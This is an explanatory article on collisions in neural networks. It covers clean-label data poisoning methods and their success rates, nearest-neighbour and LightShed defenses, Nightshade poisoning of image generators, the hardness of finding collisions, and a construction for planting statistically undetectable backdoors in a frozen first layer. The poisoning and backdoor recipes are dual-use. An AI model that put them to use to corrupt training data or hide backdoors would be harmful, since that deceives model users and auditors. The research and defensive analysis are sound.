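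The attacker adds a poison with the features (3, 3) and the label "dog". The old line puts this example on the wrong side, so retraining tilts the line. The line with the widest gap is now z₁ − z₂ = 1.5, with dogs on the side where the difference is smaller. The target's difference is 0.2, so the classifier labels it "dog". A line could still pass between the target and the poison, but it would leave almost no gap, and no line could separate them if they collided exactly.

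### Frozen and retrained features

The sketch assumes that retraining leaves the features unchanged. This is true in a common form of transfer learning, in which a developer freezes all but the last layer of a pretrained network and trains that layer on new data.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this case with InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a new last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They then targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, using a single poison each time. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The poison rotated the boundary between the classes by an average of 23 degrees.

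These conditions favoured the attacker, who had the exact weights of the feature extractor. The last layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights for only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. With many more images than weights, the trained layer might assign both the poison and the target to the target's true class, and the attack would fail.

The attack was much harder when retraining changed all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues took a small version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and continued training it with one poisoned frog image to make it label an airplane "frog". Before retraining, the poison and the airplane had nearly the same features. During retraining, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among the frogs, while the airplane's stayed among the airplanes. The final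 layer's decision boundary hardly moved. Retraining removed the near-collision because training on the labels favored features that distinguished the two images.

To make the poisons harder for the network to separate from the target, the attackers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, and made 50 poisons from different bases. Retraining then often pulled the target's features into the wrong class along with the poisons. About 60% of attacks succeeded in making the network classify a bird as a dog, and 53% in making it classify a randomly chosen airplane as a frog. For the airplanes that the network was least sure of, the rate was 70%. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed without the blending, without the feature matching, or with only one base. The attack therefore depended partly on the faint copy of the target, which may be easier to notice in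 larger images.

### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's network must craft the poisons using substitute networks, and near-collisions in one network often don't carry over to another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) addressed this by surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space instead of trying to make each one nearly collide with it.

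Their method uses a property of linear classifiers. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of poisons p₁, …, pₖ, with weights cⱼ that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose also that the last layer labels an image "dog" when w·f(x) + a is positive. Then

w·f(t) + a = Σ cⱼ (w·f(pⱼ) + a).

If every poison gives a positive value, the target does too, so any last layer that labels all the poisons "dog" must also label the target "dog". For example, poisons at (2, 3) and (4, 3) guarantee this label for a target at (3, 3), although each is one unit away. Zhu and colleagues prove that only targets inside the convex polytope formed by the poisons have this guarantee. Because the individual poisons don't have to match the target, they also show fewer visible traces of it.

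In the main test, the victim trained a new last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned images of ships. The attacker used 18 substitute networks to try to get each of 50 frog images classified as a ship. The eight victim networks all had different weights from the substitutes, and two also had different designs. Matching each poison to the target never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any victim, while the polytope attack reached or came close to 50% on most.

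The polytope attack almost always failed when every layer of the victim model was retrained. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target at several layers at once, which raised the success rate above 60% for every victim model that had the same design as one of the substitutes. GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the substitutes, remained hard to attack.

The original polytope attack often leaves the target near the polytope's edge, where a small difference between networks can push it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, instead gave all the poisons equal weight and minimised the distance

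‖f(t) − (1/k) Σ f(pⱼ)‖,

which puts the target near the centre. Averaged over eight victims with frozen features, their attack succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisons, compared with 37.25% for the original. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%, and the new method took 7 minutes instead of 603 because it didn't have to search for the best weights. The advantage was larger when the victim retrained every layer, at up to 27 percentage points on average. But when the attacker's substitutes and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

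Aghakhani and colleagues also targeted physical objects, which can look different in each photograph. They placed the average features of several views of a car at the centre of the polytope. With five views, the attack succeeded on about half of the views it had not used, 16 percentage points more than with one view.

### Which settings shrink the effect?

These success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original tests of two of the attacks, then changed one condition at a time.

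| Condition | Matching one point (Shafahi and colleagues) | Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% |
| Victim pretrained with a more common method, including random flips and crops | 51% | 12% or 19% (the paper gives both) |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same as original) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale | 7% | 80% |
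| Features pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network design unknown | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

The drop for mirrored images matters in practice because an attacker may know which car or face a system will see, but rarely knows the exact photograph. The result for different pretraining data is more worrying. In the original tests, the victim pretrained and fine-tuned the network on overlapping or closely related images. Removing this overlap made the simpler attack much weaker but didn't weaken the polytope attack.

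Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested the attacks under the same conditions. The victim used a frozen feature extractor and 2,500 new images, 25 of them poisoned by changing pixel values by at most 8. When the attacker had the exact extractor, the bullseye attack succeeded 85% of the time, the convex polytope attack 33%, and the attack that matches one point 22%. When the victim used a different network, the rates fell to 8.5%, 7% and 7%. Even these rates may overstate the effect, because the victims misclassified 20% to 25% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2% to 3% of targets would have received the attacker's label without any poison.

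More poisons can partly make up for not knowing the victim's network. With 250 poisons made on several networks at once, matching one point succeeded 69% of the time on unseen networks, but each class had only 250 images, so the attacker had altered the entire base class. An attacker who relies on web scraping would struggle to alter a whole class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, and no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

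A network trained from random weights is usually harder to poison with near-collisions, because its features don't exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The bullseye attack reached 44% on TinyImageNet, another image dataset, but this was only 11 successes in 25 trials. *MetaPoison* (2020) treats feature matching as a heuristic and instead tries to predict how the poisons will affect training. It reports the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from scratch, so a network that resists near-collisions may still be vulnerable to other poisoning attacks.

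These tests used small images and older networks, so we can't assume the same success rates for the large pretrained encoders that developers fine-tune today. The mechanism suggests that the risk is greatest when a developer adds a new last layer to a frozen public encoder, because the attacker knows the encoder's weights and its features stay fixed. Fine-tuning the encoder can move the features of two near-colliding inputs apart, but a small amount of fine-tuning may barely change them.

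### Filtering by nearest neighbours

The near-collision that makes a poisoned image effective can also make it detectable. A poisoned dog image has the label "dog", but its features lie among those of fish images. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to clean the training set. The method finds the k images with the most similar features to each training image, and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among these neighbours.

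Suppose there are two poisons among many fish, and k = 3. At least two of each poison's three nearest neighbours are fish, so "fish" is the majority label and the filter removes both poisons. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisons. A defender doesn't know that number, but can choose a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. A much larger k also removes many good images.

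The filter caught 799 of 800 poisons made by matching one point and removed 0.6% of the clean images. It caught all 510 polytope poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean images, and none of the attacks then succeeded. A simpler filter that removes the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the 800. Training the feature extractor to resist adversarial examples stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks but cut accuracy from about 94% to 85%.

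Several conditions weaken the nearest-neighbour filter:

- *More poisons than expected.* In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, k = 10 completely stopped the bullseye attack with five poisons. With ten poisons, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time, and k had to rise to 22 to stop almost all attempts.
- *Few examples of the target's class.* If poisons outnumber the genuine fish, they can win the vote. Peri and colleagues suggest copying the images of small classes until all classes are the same size, which restored nearly perfect protection in their tests.
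- *A target that belongs to none of the classes.* Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make pictures of flowers pass as ships in a classifier with no flower class. The poisons then had no large group of correctly labelled flowers around them. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it took a k of more than 150, which removed over 70 of the 500 training images, including 45 clean ones.

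The attackers in these tests did not design their poisons to evade the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker could add extra poisons close to the first ones, so that the filter counts them as support for each other's labels. The filter also needs features in which the classes already form separate groups, so it works better for a developer who starts from a good pretrained network than for one who trains from scratch.

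### Nightshade

Artists can use a related method against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. The poisoned model might draw a cat whenever any user asks for a dog, so the attack isn't limited to one target image.

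To poison the word "dog", Nightshade starts with a real picture of a dog and a matching caption. It asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat", then alters the dog picture until its features resemble those of the generated cat. Write F for the generator's image encoder, x for the dog picture, δ for the alteration and c for the cat picture. Nightshade minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(c)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

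The first term produces the near-collision, as in the attack by Shafahi and colleagues. The second penalises the alteration only when its visibility, measured with LPIPS, exceeds a limit p. People see a dog with a matching caption, but the generator learns from features that resemble a cat's. Developers of this kind of generator usually keep the image encoder fixed while training the rest, which may explain why training doesn't remove the near-collision.

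Shan and colleagues trained one image generator from scratch on a million images and updated three pretrained ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. With 50 poisoned examples for a word, 70% to 80% of the pictures generated for that word were wrong. With 200, more than 84% were wrong. A comparable effect required 500 to 1,000 ordinary mislabelled pictures, such as cats with dog captions, which are also much easier to spot.

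This efficiency depends on the poisons being consistent, as well as on feature matching. Shan and colleagues also tried the alterations made by Glaze, an earlier tool that shifts a picture's features to hinder copying of an artist's style. They needed about 800 examples, roughly as many as with mislabelled pictures. Nightshade's captions focus on the target word, and its cat pictures are typical examples from a generator, so its poisons reinforce each other during training.

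A few hundred poisons might not be enough against a commercial model. In the model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the targeted word. At that rate, attacking a word with 240,000 related images would take about 4,800 poisons. More than 92% of the words in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, appear with fewer than 240,000 images, though counting images with related words raises the totals. Many artists would therefore have to target the same word, or a developer would have to add their pictures in a small update.

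### LightShed

Developers can also try to remove the alterations before training. Anyone can run the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, apply them to clean pictures and use the results to train a network that recognises the alterations.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method step by step. LightShed's network takes a picture x and estimates the alteration δ̂ that a protection tool has added. If the estimate contains enough detail, as measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture as protected. It then subtracts the estimate:

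x_clean = x − δ̂.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and Foerster and colleagues report that it effectively removed the poison. It also worked against Glaze. One network can detect the alterations made by several protection tools, probably because they are more regular than the underlying pictures. LightShed looks for this pattern in the pixels, so it exploits a different weakness from nearest-neighbour filtering, which looks for a mismatch between features and labels.

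Removing the protection from pictures is a greater threat to artists than detecting it, because removal lets a developer train on the pictures anyway. A developer who detects protected pictures and discards them has done what the artists wanted. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total. Improving these tools won't strengthen the protection on copies that developers have already collected.

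Newer removal methods may not need examples from the protection tools. LightShed learns from matching pairs of clean and protected pictures, while *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) cleans protected pictures with general-purpose image-editing models, without such pairs. If this works reliably, keeping a new protection tool private would no longer stop developers from removing its alterations.

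## Can collisions be hard to find, or planted in secret?

Collisions can be hard to find even when a network's weights are public, if the inputs must be whole numbers. A trainer can also plant a near-collision that outsiders probably can't find. The proofs of both results use mathematical models with random weights and don't cover the networks that image and language services normally use.

### From linear algebra to a lattice problem

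If inputs can take any real value, linear algebra finds a null-space collision almost at once. Take a layer with four inputs and one output, whose weight matrix is the single row

A = (0.94, 1.31, 0.46, 1.75).

Raising the first input by 1.31 and lowering the second by 0.94 leaves the output unchanged, because 0.94 × 1.31 − 1.31 × 0.94 = 0. A computer can solve the same kind of equations for thousands of inputs in seconds.

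Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers and each may change by at most 1. There are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 possible changes, and none leaves the output unchanged. The closest are (0, 1, 1, −1) and its negative. The first changes the output by 1.31 + 0.46 − 1.75 = 0.02. For example, (5, 5, 5, 5) gives 22.30 and (5, 6, 6, 4) gives 22.32. Trying 80 changes is easy, but a layer with 784 inputs has about 10³⁷⁴, which is far too many to try. Rounding an exact solution to whole numbers usually produces a change that alters the output.

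This search is a lattice problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. Each whole-number change z gives a vector (z, C·Az), where C is a large number. These vectors form a lattice, and one of them is short only if z is small and Az is very close to zero, so a near-collision corresponds to an unusually short vector. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for fast ways to find such vectors and have found none that work for general lattices in high dimensions. Several encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of related problems.

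### Finding collisions in one random layer

Benedetti and colleagues studied how hard it is to find collisions in the one-layer network φ(Ax). The input x is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. A is a random m × n matrix whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, and the activation φ turns each of the m entries of Ax into +1 or −1. The attacker sees A but can't choose it.

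The density α = m/n measures how much the layer compresses its input. If α is below 1, there are more possible inputs (2ⁿ) than outputs (2ᵐ), so collisions must exist. The activation gives the same output for every value at or above a threshold κ. An attacker can therefore ignore what the activation does below κ and look for two inputs that push all m values to κ or above, since those inputs collide.

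How far the attacker can push the values depends on α. Each entry of x multiplies one column of A by +1 or −1. If the attacker chooses every sign to raise the average of the m values, that average reaches about 0.8/√α. The attacker can get all the values into the flat part if κ is far below 1/√α, but no input can do this if κ is far above it.

For the easy case, Benedetti and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds the two inputs, x and y, one entry at a time:

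1. In a first block of entries, give x and y opposite signs, so that they differ in a fixed share of their entries.
2. For each later entry, give x and y the same sign. Choose the sign that best raises the values that are still low, by giving a value s the weight e^(−0.8s).
3. Reserve the last entries for the values that are still too low, and concentrate on a group half as large in each round.

Suppose two of the values are 0.2 and 1.5, which gives them weights of about 0.85 and 0.30. With a plus sign, the next column would change them by 0.3 and −0.4. The weighted sum, 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.135, is positive, so the algorithm chooses plus and the values become 0.5 and 1.1. If the algorithm had used an unweighted sum, it would have chosen minus and lowered the smaller value to −0.1.

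Benedetti and colleagues prove that this algorithm succeeds with at least a fixed positive probability, however large the network, if α is small enough and κ is below a small constant times 1/√α. In their simulations, the success rate stayed near 100% for α = 0.16 and κ = 0.03, but fell towards zero as the network grew for α = 0.30 and κ = 0.09. In the second case, κ is about 5% of 1/√α, so the algorithm fails at values of κ well below those at which the flat part can no longer be reached.

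Other methods can go further. Approximate message passing appears to find second preimages for densities up to about 1.1 if the activation records only whether a value is positive or negative. ReLU outputs zero for every negative value, so reversing the signs in the algorithm to make every value negative would produce two inputs whose features are all zero. This requires a random layer with ±1 inputs, no added constants and far fewer units than inputs.

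### The overlap gap

To block this strategy, Benedetti and colleagues use an activation that changes sign K times between −κ and κ, at random points that differ from unit to unit. If the sign changes at −1, 0.2 and 1.4, for example, inputs of 0 and 0.3 give opposite outputs, as do 0.3 and 1.5. If κ is well above 1/√α, the attacker can't push all the values onto the flat part and has to match the outputs in the oscillating part.

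They prove a result about collisions whose two inputs differ in a fixed share of their entries. With enough sign changes, these collisions have an *overlap gap*. This means that among any r such colliding pairs, there are at least two whose similarity to each other, measured entry by entry, falls outside a certain middle range.

The proof counts the possible exceptions. There are at most 2²ⁿ choices for the first pair and far fewer for each of the others, which must resemble it. With enough sign changes, the chance that all r pairs collide at one unit is about 2⁻ʳ, as if each match were a coin toss. The chance that they collide at all αn units is then about 2^(−αrn). For α = ½ and r = 10, this is 2⁻⁵ⁿ. If the other nine pairs together multiply the number of choices by at most 2ⁿ, the expected number of exceptions is at most

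2²ⁿ × 2ⁿ × 2⁻⁵ⁿ = 2⁻²ⁿ,

which is practically zero for large n.

Online algorithms fail because of the gap. They read A one column at a time and must fix the matching entries of x and y before they see the next column. The algorithm for the easy case is online. The proof considers running an online algorithm on r matrices that share their first t columns but have different random columns after that. All the runs make the same choices for the shared columns. For the remaining columns, the proof flips signs at random, which doesn't affect whether a pair collides but makes the choices unrelated. A suitable t then puts the overlaps between the results in the forbidden range.

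If the algorithm succeeds on one matrix with probability p, it succeeds on all r matrices with probability at least pʳ. When it succeeds on all r, it almost always produces a set of collisions that, by the counting argument, hardly ever exists. So p must shrink exponentially as n grows.

### What remains unproved

An attacker who has the weights can work offline, studying the whole matrix before choosing anything and revising earlier choices. Benedetti and colleagues have not proved that collisions are hard to find with such methods, which include algebraic, lattice-based, message-passing and quantum algorithms. But they conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find collisions between widely different inputs once α is close enough to 1.

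An overlap gap is evidence for this conjecture but doesn't prove it. Random systems of equations that specify whether certain sums of zeros and ones are odd or even can also have such gaps, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly.

The proof also doesn't cover pairs of inputs that differ in only a few entries. Benedetti and colleagues suggest avoiding such pairs by encoding messages with an error-correcting code before they enter the network. The code turns any two different messages into inputs that differ in many entries, so any collision between messages would be of the kind the proof covers.

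The model has one layer, random weights, ±1 inputs and an unusual activation, which makes it very different from any network in common use. The number of sign changes that the proof requires also grows at least as fast as 2ʳr³, which is about a million for r = 10. The case of a simpler activation, which changes sign only at −κ and κ, is still open. For κ ≈ 0.675 and α ≈ 0.9, for example, nobody has found a fast algorithm for finding collisions or a proof that they are hard to find.

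In related work on collisions between weight settings, Benedetti and colleagues calculated that a one-layer network with a regularly oscillating activation also has an overlap gap. Message-passing algorithms stopped finding collisions at densities well below where they predicted the gap, which fits the conjecture that the problem is hard.

### How a trainer can plant a near-collision

Someone who chooses the weights can reverse the search by picking z first and then building a matrix that almost cancels it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to give a trainer a secret vector z of +1s and −1s. For every input x,

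A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so x and x + z have nearly the same features after the first layer. If the later layers don't magnify the difference too much, the outputs also nearly match.

The trainer picks z at random, then creates each row of A by drawing random weights and correcting them slightly. Suppose that z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the random row is (0.9, −0.3, −1.2, 0.4). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.4. Subtracting 0.1 × z changes the row to (0.8, −0.2, −1.3, 0.3), and the sum becomes zero. The real method leaves a tiny random remainder. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, the typical correction is only about 0.01 per weight, while the weights are around 1 in size.

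The corrected matrix looks normal because an untampered random matrix also maps some vectors like z close to zero. For any fixed z, the chance that all m entries of Az are smaller than κ√n is roughly κᵐ. (Here κ measures how close Az is to zero and is unrelated to an activation.) There are 2ⁿ possible vectors, so the expected number that meet this condition is about 2ⁿκᵐ, which falls to 1 when κ = 2^(−n/m). The trainer plants a vector about as good as the best one expected by chance, and knows which vector it is.

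Everyone else has to search for it. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, suitable vectors exist down to about κ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. The best efficient method that Bogdanov and colleagues cite reaches about κ = √(m/n) = 0.1. Anyone who could efficiently reach a κ well below 1/√n = 0.01 could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

### The three constraints and the theorem

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

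- *The first layer is random, compresses its input and never changes during training.* Its weights come from a bell curve.
- *The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz,* meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor. If they could shrink distances freely, outsiders might find easy collisions there. This condition excludes ReLU and any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs.
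- *The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.* Otherwise anyone could use the null space of the first layer.

Under these conditions, a trainer can modify any efficient training method so that it also produces a secret z. The first of two guarantees is an upper bound of Õ(√(m/n)) on how well any test can distinguish the planted model from an honest one, where the tilde means logarithmic factors are omitted. This bound holds even if the tester sees all the weights and has unlimited computing power.

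The second guarantee concerns the strength of the backdoor. This is the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. The strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The proof works by contradiction. If an outsider found two inputs with sufficiently close outputs, the first-layer features would also have to be close, because the later layers can't shrink distances much. Subtracting one input from the other would then solve the lattice problem.

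For n/m = 100, ignoring logarithmic and polynomial factors, the detection bound is √(1/100) = 0.1 and the strength is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The numbers are very different for layers that compress less. This table ignores constants and logarithms and sets β to 1. A strength below 1 means the theorem guarantees the trainer no advantage.

| First layer | n/m | √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Strength after dividing by √(nm) |
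| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs | 100 | 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| 768 inputs, 192 outputs (the size of DeiT-Tiny's patch layer) | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 784 inputs, 256 outputs (the authors' demonstration) | 3.1 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.02 |

The guarantee can also disappear in deep networks. The theorem allows leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With the common slope of 0.01, the guaranteed strength falls by a factor of 100 per layer, so about 14 layers would eliminate it even for n/m = 100. The trainer's advantage may be larger than guaranteed, because the proof assumes the worst case at every layer.

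Computer arithmetic imposes another limit, because a strength of 2¹⁰⁰ requires an Az of about 10⁻²⁸ and 32-bit weights aren't precise enough for that. Rounding 10,000 such weights would leave each entry of Az at roughly 10⁻⁶. The trainer could still do millions of times better than the best known search.

### Could an auditor detect the planting?

With a detection bound of 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 15% of planted ones. Cryptographers normally want this difference to be *negligible*, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the system grows. Here it shrinks only like √(m/n), so reducing it to 0.01 would take a first layer with 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs.

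Bogdanov and colleagues use a simple test, the sum of all the squared weights, to show that the bound is nearly exact. Planting removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the expected sum by about m. For 100 rows of 10,000 weights, the expected sum falls from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, but the sums for honest matrices vary by about 1,400 either way. Judging whether a model is honest or planted with this test would be right about 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

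One model therefore gives an auditor almost no evidence, but many models together can give more. If a trainer planted a vector in every model, an auditor with about 1,800 independently generated first layers of this size could expect their combined total to be three standard deviations too low. Few trainers release that many models. The bound therefore protects a dishonest trainer who sells a few models better than one who sells thousands.

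Older backdoors offered weaker guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues compare their method with a 2022 method by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, which planted sensitivity-based adversarial examples. When testers could see the weights, the planting was undetectable only to those with limited computing power. In one version, outsiders could find even stronger adversarial examples without the secret.

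### What the planted vector can do

Adding z to a picture changes every colour value by one brightness level, which nobody would notice. To make a visible change, the trainer can add a multiple such as 50z. This multiplies Az by 50, but 50Az is still tiny. The new picture looks like the original covered with static.

Because z is random, the trainer can't use it to make a photograph of a cat match a chosen photograph of a dog. The trainer therefore has much less control than the forced matches against NeuralHash gave. The backdoor might still help someone get a badly damaged picture accepted as clean. Using the backdoor can reveal it, because anyone who obtains both x and x + z can subtract one from the other to recover z.

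The most restrictive condition is that the first layer must be random and stay frozen. Such layers are useful because random compression roughly preserves distances. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 typically changes the distance between two inputs by only about 7%, after rescaling. But most image classifiers and language models train their first layer. Each training step would change Az, since the training inputs are generally not at right angles to z, and the near-collision would fade unless the trainer kept correcting the weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

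A customer who wants a random first layer can also prevent planted collisions by requiring the trainer to generate the layer with a standard procedure from a random number that someone else picks. The trainer then can't build the weights around a secret vector.

### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to produce embeddings, with a frozen first layer that turns 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using these embeddings labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They then shifted the pixel values towards grey to leave room for a multiple of z, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

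In their example, Bogdanov and colleagues add the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding is much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot is. This shows that the construction works in a trained network, but not that it is undetectable. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at n/m ≈ 3, and they left the actual detection distance for future work.

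They also tested how hard it is to find planted vectors in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. For the planted vectors, Az had a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shortest lengths from three search methods were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger.

These vectors are far better than any that an honest matrix of the same size would normally contain, so someone with unlimited computing power could detect the planting by trying every possible z. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no *efficient* test exists, but they haven't proved it. They tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, only on layers with up to 50 inputs. Stronger lattice algorithms exist, and 100 dimensions is small by cryptographers' standards, so the tests are weak evidence of what an expert could find.

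### Proving who trained a model

The same secret could help an honest trainer prove where a model came from. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can then run the model on z and on a vector of zeros. If the outputs are close enough, the claim passes. The check doesn't require access to the weights, and under the lattice assumption nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes.

The proof works only once, because anyone can repeat it after z is revealed. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest combining the check with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they know a secret without revealing it. The trainer could then prove the claim many times.

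The guarantee protects against forged proofs for the model as released, but not against changes to a stolen copy. A thief could choose a new vector and correct the first layer as the trainer did. With 10,000 inputs, this would change each weight by about 0.01 and hardly affect the model's behaviour. The stolen copy would then pass the check with the thief's vector and probably fail it with the original one. A dated public record of the original model and its proof would help settle the dispute. Even then, the proof shows only who generated the first layer, and someone else may have trained the rest.

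### Do Anthropic's lattice results affect these guarantees?

The guarantee against outsiders depends on lattice problems remaining hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its AI models, for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm attacks module lattices. These have extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient but may also help attackers.

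The backdoor theorem assumes that problems on general, unstructured lattices are hard. According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no better attack on these lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them. The new algorithm therefore doesn't undermine the assumption that Bogdanov and colleagues use. The overlap gap proof doesn't depend on lattice assumptions.

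*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that the algorithm's running time grows fairly slowly with the degree of the structure but exponentially with a power of the rank, which is roughly the number of structured blocks. A lattice without structure has a degree of 1 and a rank equal to its full dimension, so the algorithm offers no shortcut for it.

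CIRG estimates that even for structured lattices, the new attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks on the current encryption standards, and those older attacks are already far from practical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the new attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

The discovery does weaken one of Bogdanov and colleagues' supporting arguments, that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. The standards remain unbroken, but an AI model has now found an unexpected algorithm for the kind of problem that two of them rely on. If a future attack worked on unstructured lattices, the trainer's secret vector would still produce near-collisions, but outsiders might be able to find equally good ones.

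## Can networks be built or trained to avoid harmful collisions?

Designers can prevent exact collisions in most of a network's layers, but not in a whole classifier. A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores must give some different images the same scores, so a designer can only choose which differences it discards and at which layer. No training method tested so far reliably discards only unimportant differences, and training a network to ignore small changes can make it ignore important ones too. Outside checks, such as a second network, can catch some of the remaining collisions.

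### Invertible and bi-Lipschitz layers

An invertible layer gives every input a different output, and anyone who has the output can calculate the input. One common design splits the input into two parts, u and v, and outputs (u, v + g(u)). If g squares its input, (3, 5) becomes (3, 14), and subtracting 3² from 14 recovers the 5. Although g gives the same value for 3 and −3, the layer loses no information because it also passes u on unchanged. The fully invertible RevNet that Jacobsen and colleagues tested uses layers of this kind.

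Invertibility rules out exact collisions but not approximate ones. A layer that outputs (x₁, 0.001x₂) is invertible, yet (5, 0) and (5, 100) have features only 0.1 apart. A bi-Lipschitz layer meets a stricter condition. For some positive constants a and b, and for all inputs x and y,

a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖.

The left side limits collisions and the right side limits sensitivity. With a = 0.5, two inputs that are 100 apart have features at least 50 apart. The constants multiply from layer to layer, so after ten such layers the guaranteed distance between the same two inputs is only about 0.1.

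For a linear layer, the best values of a and b are the smallest and largest factors by which the weights stretch any direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a large ratio of b to a forces a compromise. If b is 1,000 times a, scaling the weights so that b = 1 leaves a = 0.001, and changes in some directions barely affect the layer's output. Scaling them so that a = 1 makes b = 1,000, and the layer greatly magnifies small changes in other directions.

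Bringing a and b close together also has a drawback, because feature distances then closely follow pixel distances. A photograph and a slightly shifted copy might have a pixel distance of 100, while a handwritten 3 and a version altered to look like a 5 might have a pixel distance of only 50. If a = 0.7 and b = 1, the features of the first pair are at least 70 apart and those of the second pair are at most 50 apart. Any distance threshold high enough to count the shifted copy as a match therefore also counts the altered digit as a match.

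### How wide an injective ReLU layer must be

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* gives an exact condition for avoiding collisions in a layer that multiplies its input by W and applies a ReLU. For every input x, the rows w of W for which w·x ≥ 0 must span the input space, meaning that they include as many linearly independent rows as x has coordinates. With two coordinates, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) fail at (−1, −1), where both units output zero. Adding the rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) fixes this, because each coordinate then has one unit for its positive values and another for its negative values.

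An injective layer of this type needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. A row whose product with x is positive has a negative product with −x, so x and −x need separate sets of active rows, each with at least as many rows as the layer has inputs.

The four-row layer is also bi-Lipschitz. For one input, its pair of units turns 1 into (1, 0) and −1 into (0, 1). These two values are 2 apart, and their features are about 1.41 apart. No other pair of values shrinks the distance more, so a ≈ 0.71 and b = 1 for any number of inputs. Leaky ReLU makes a layer injective without the doubling, but with the common slope of 0.01 it turns −100 and −200 into −1 and −2, so a is only 0.01.

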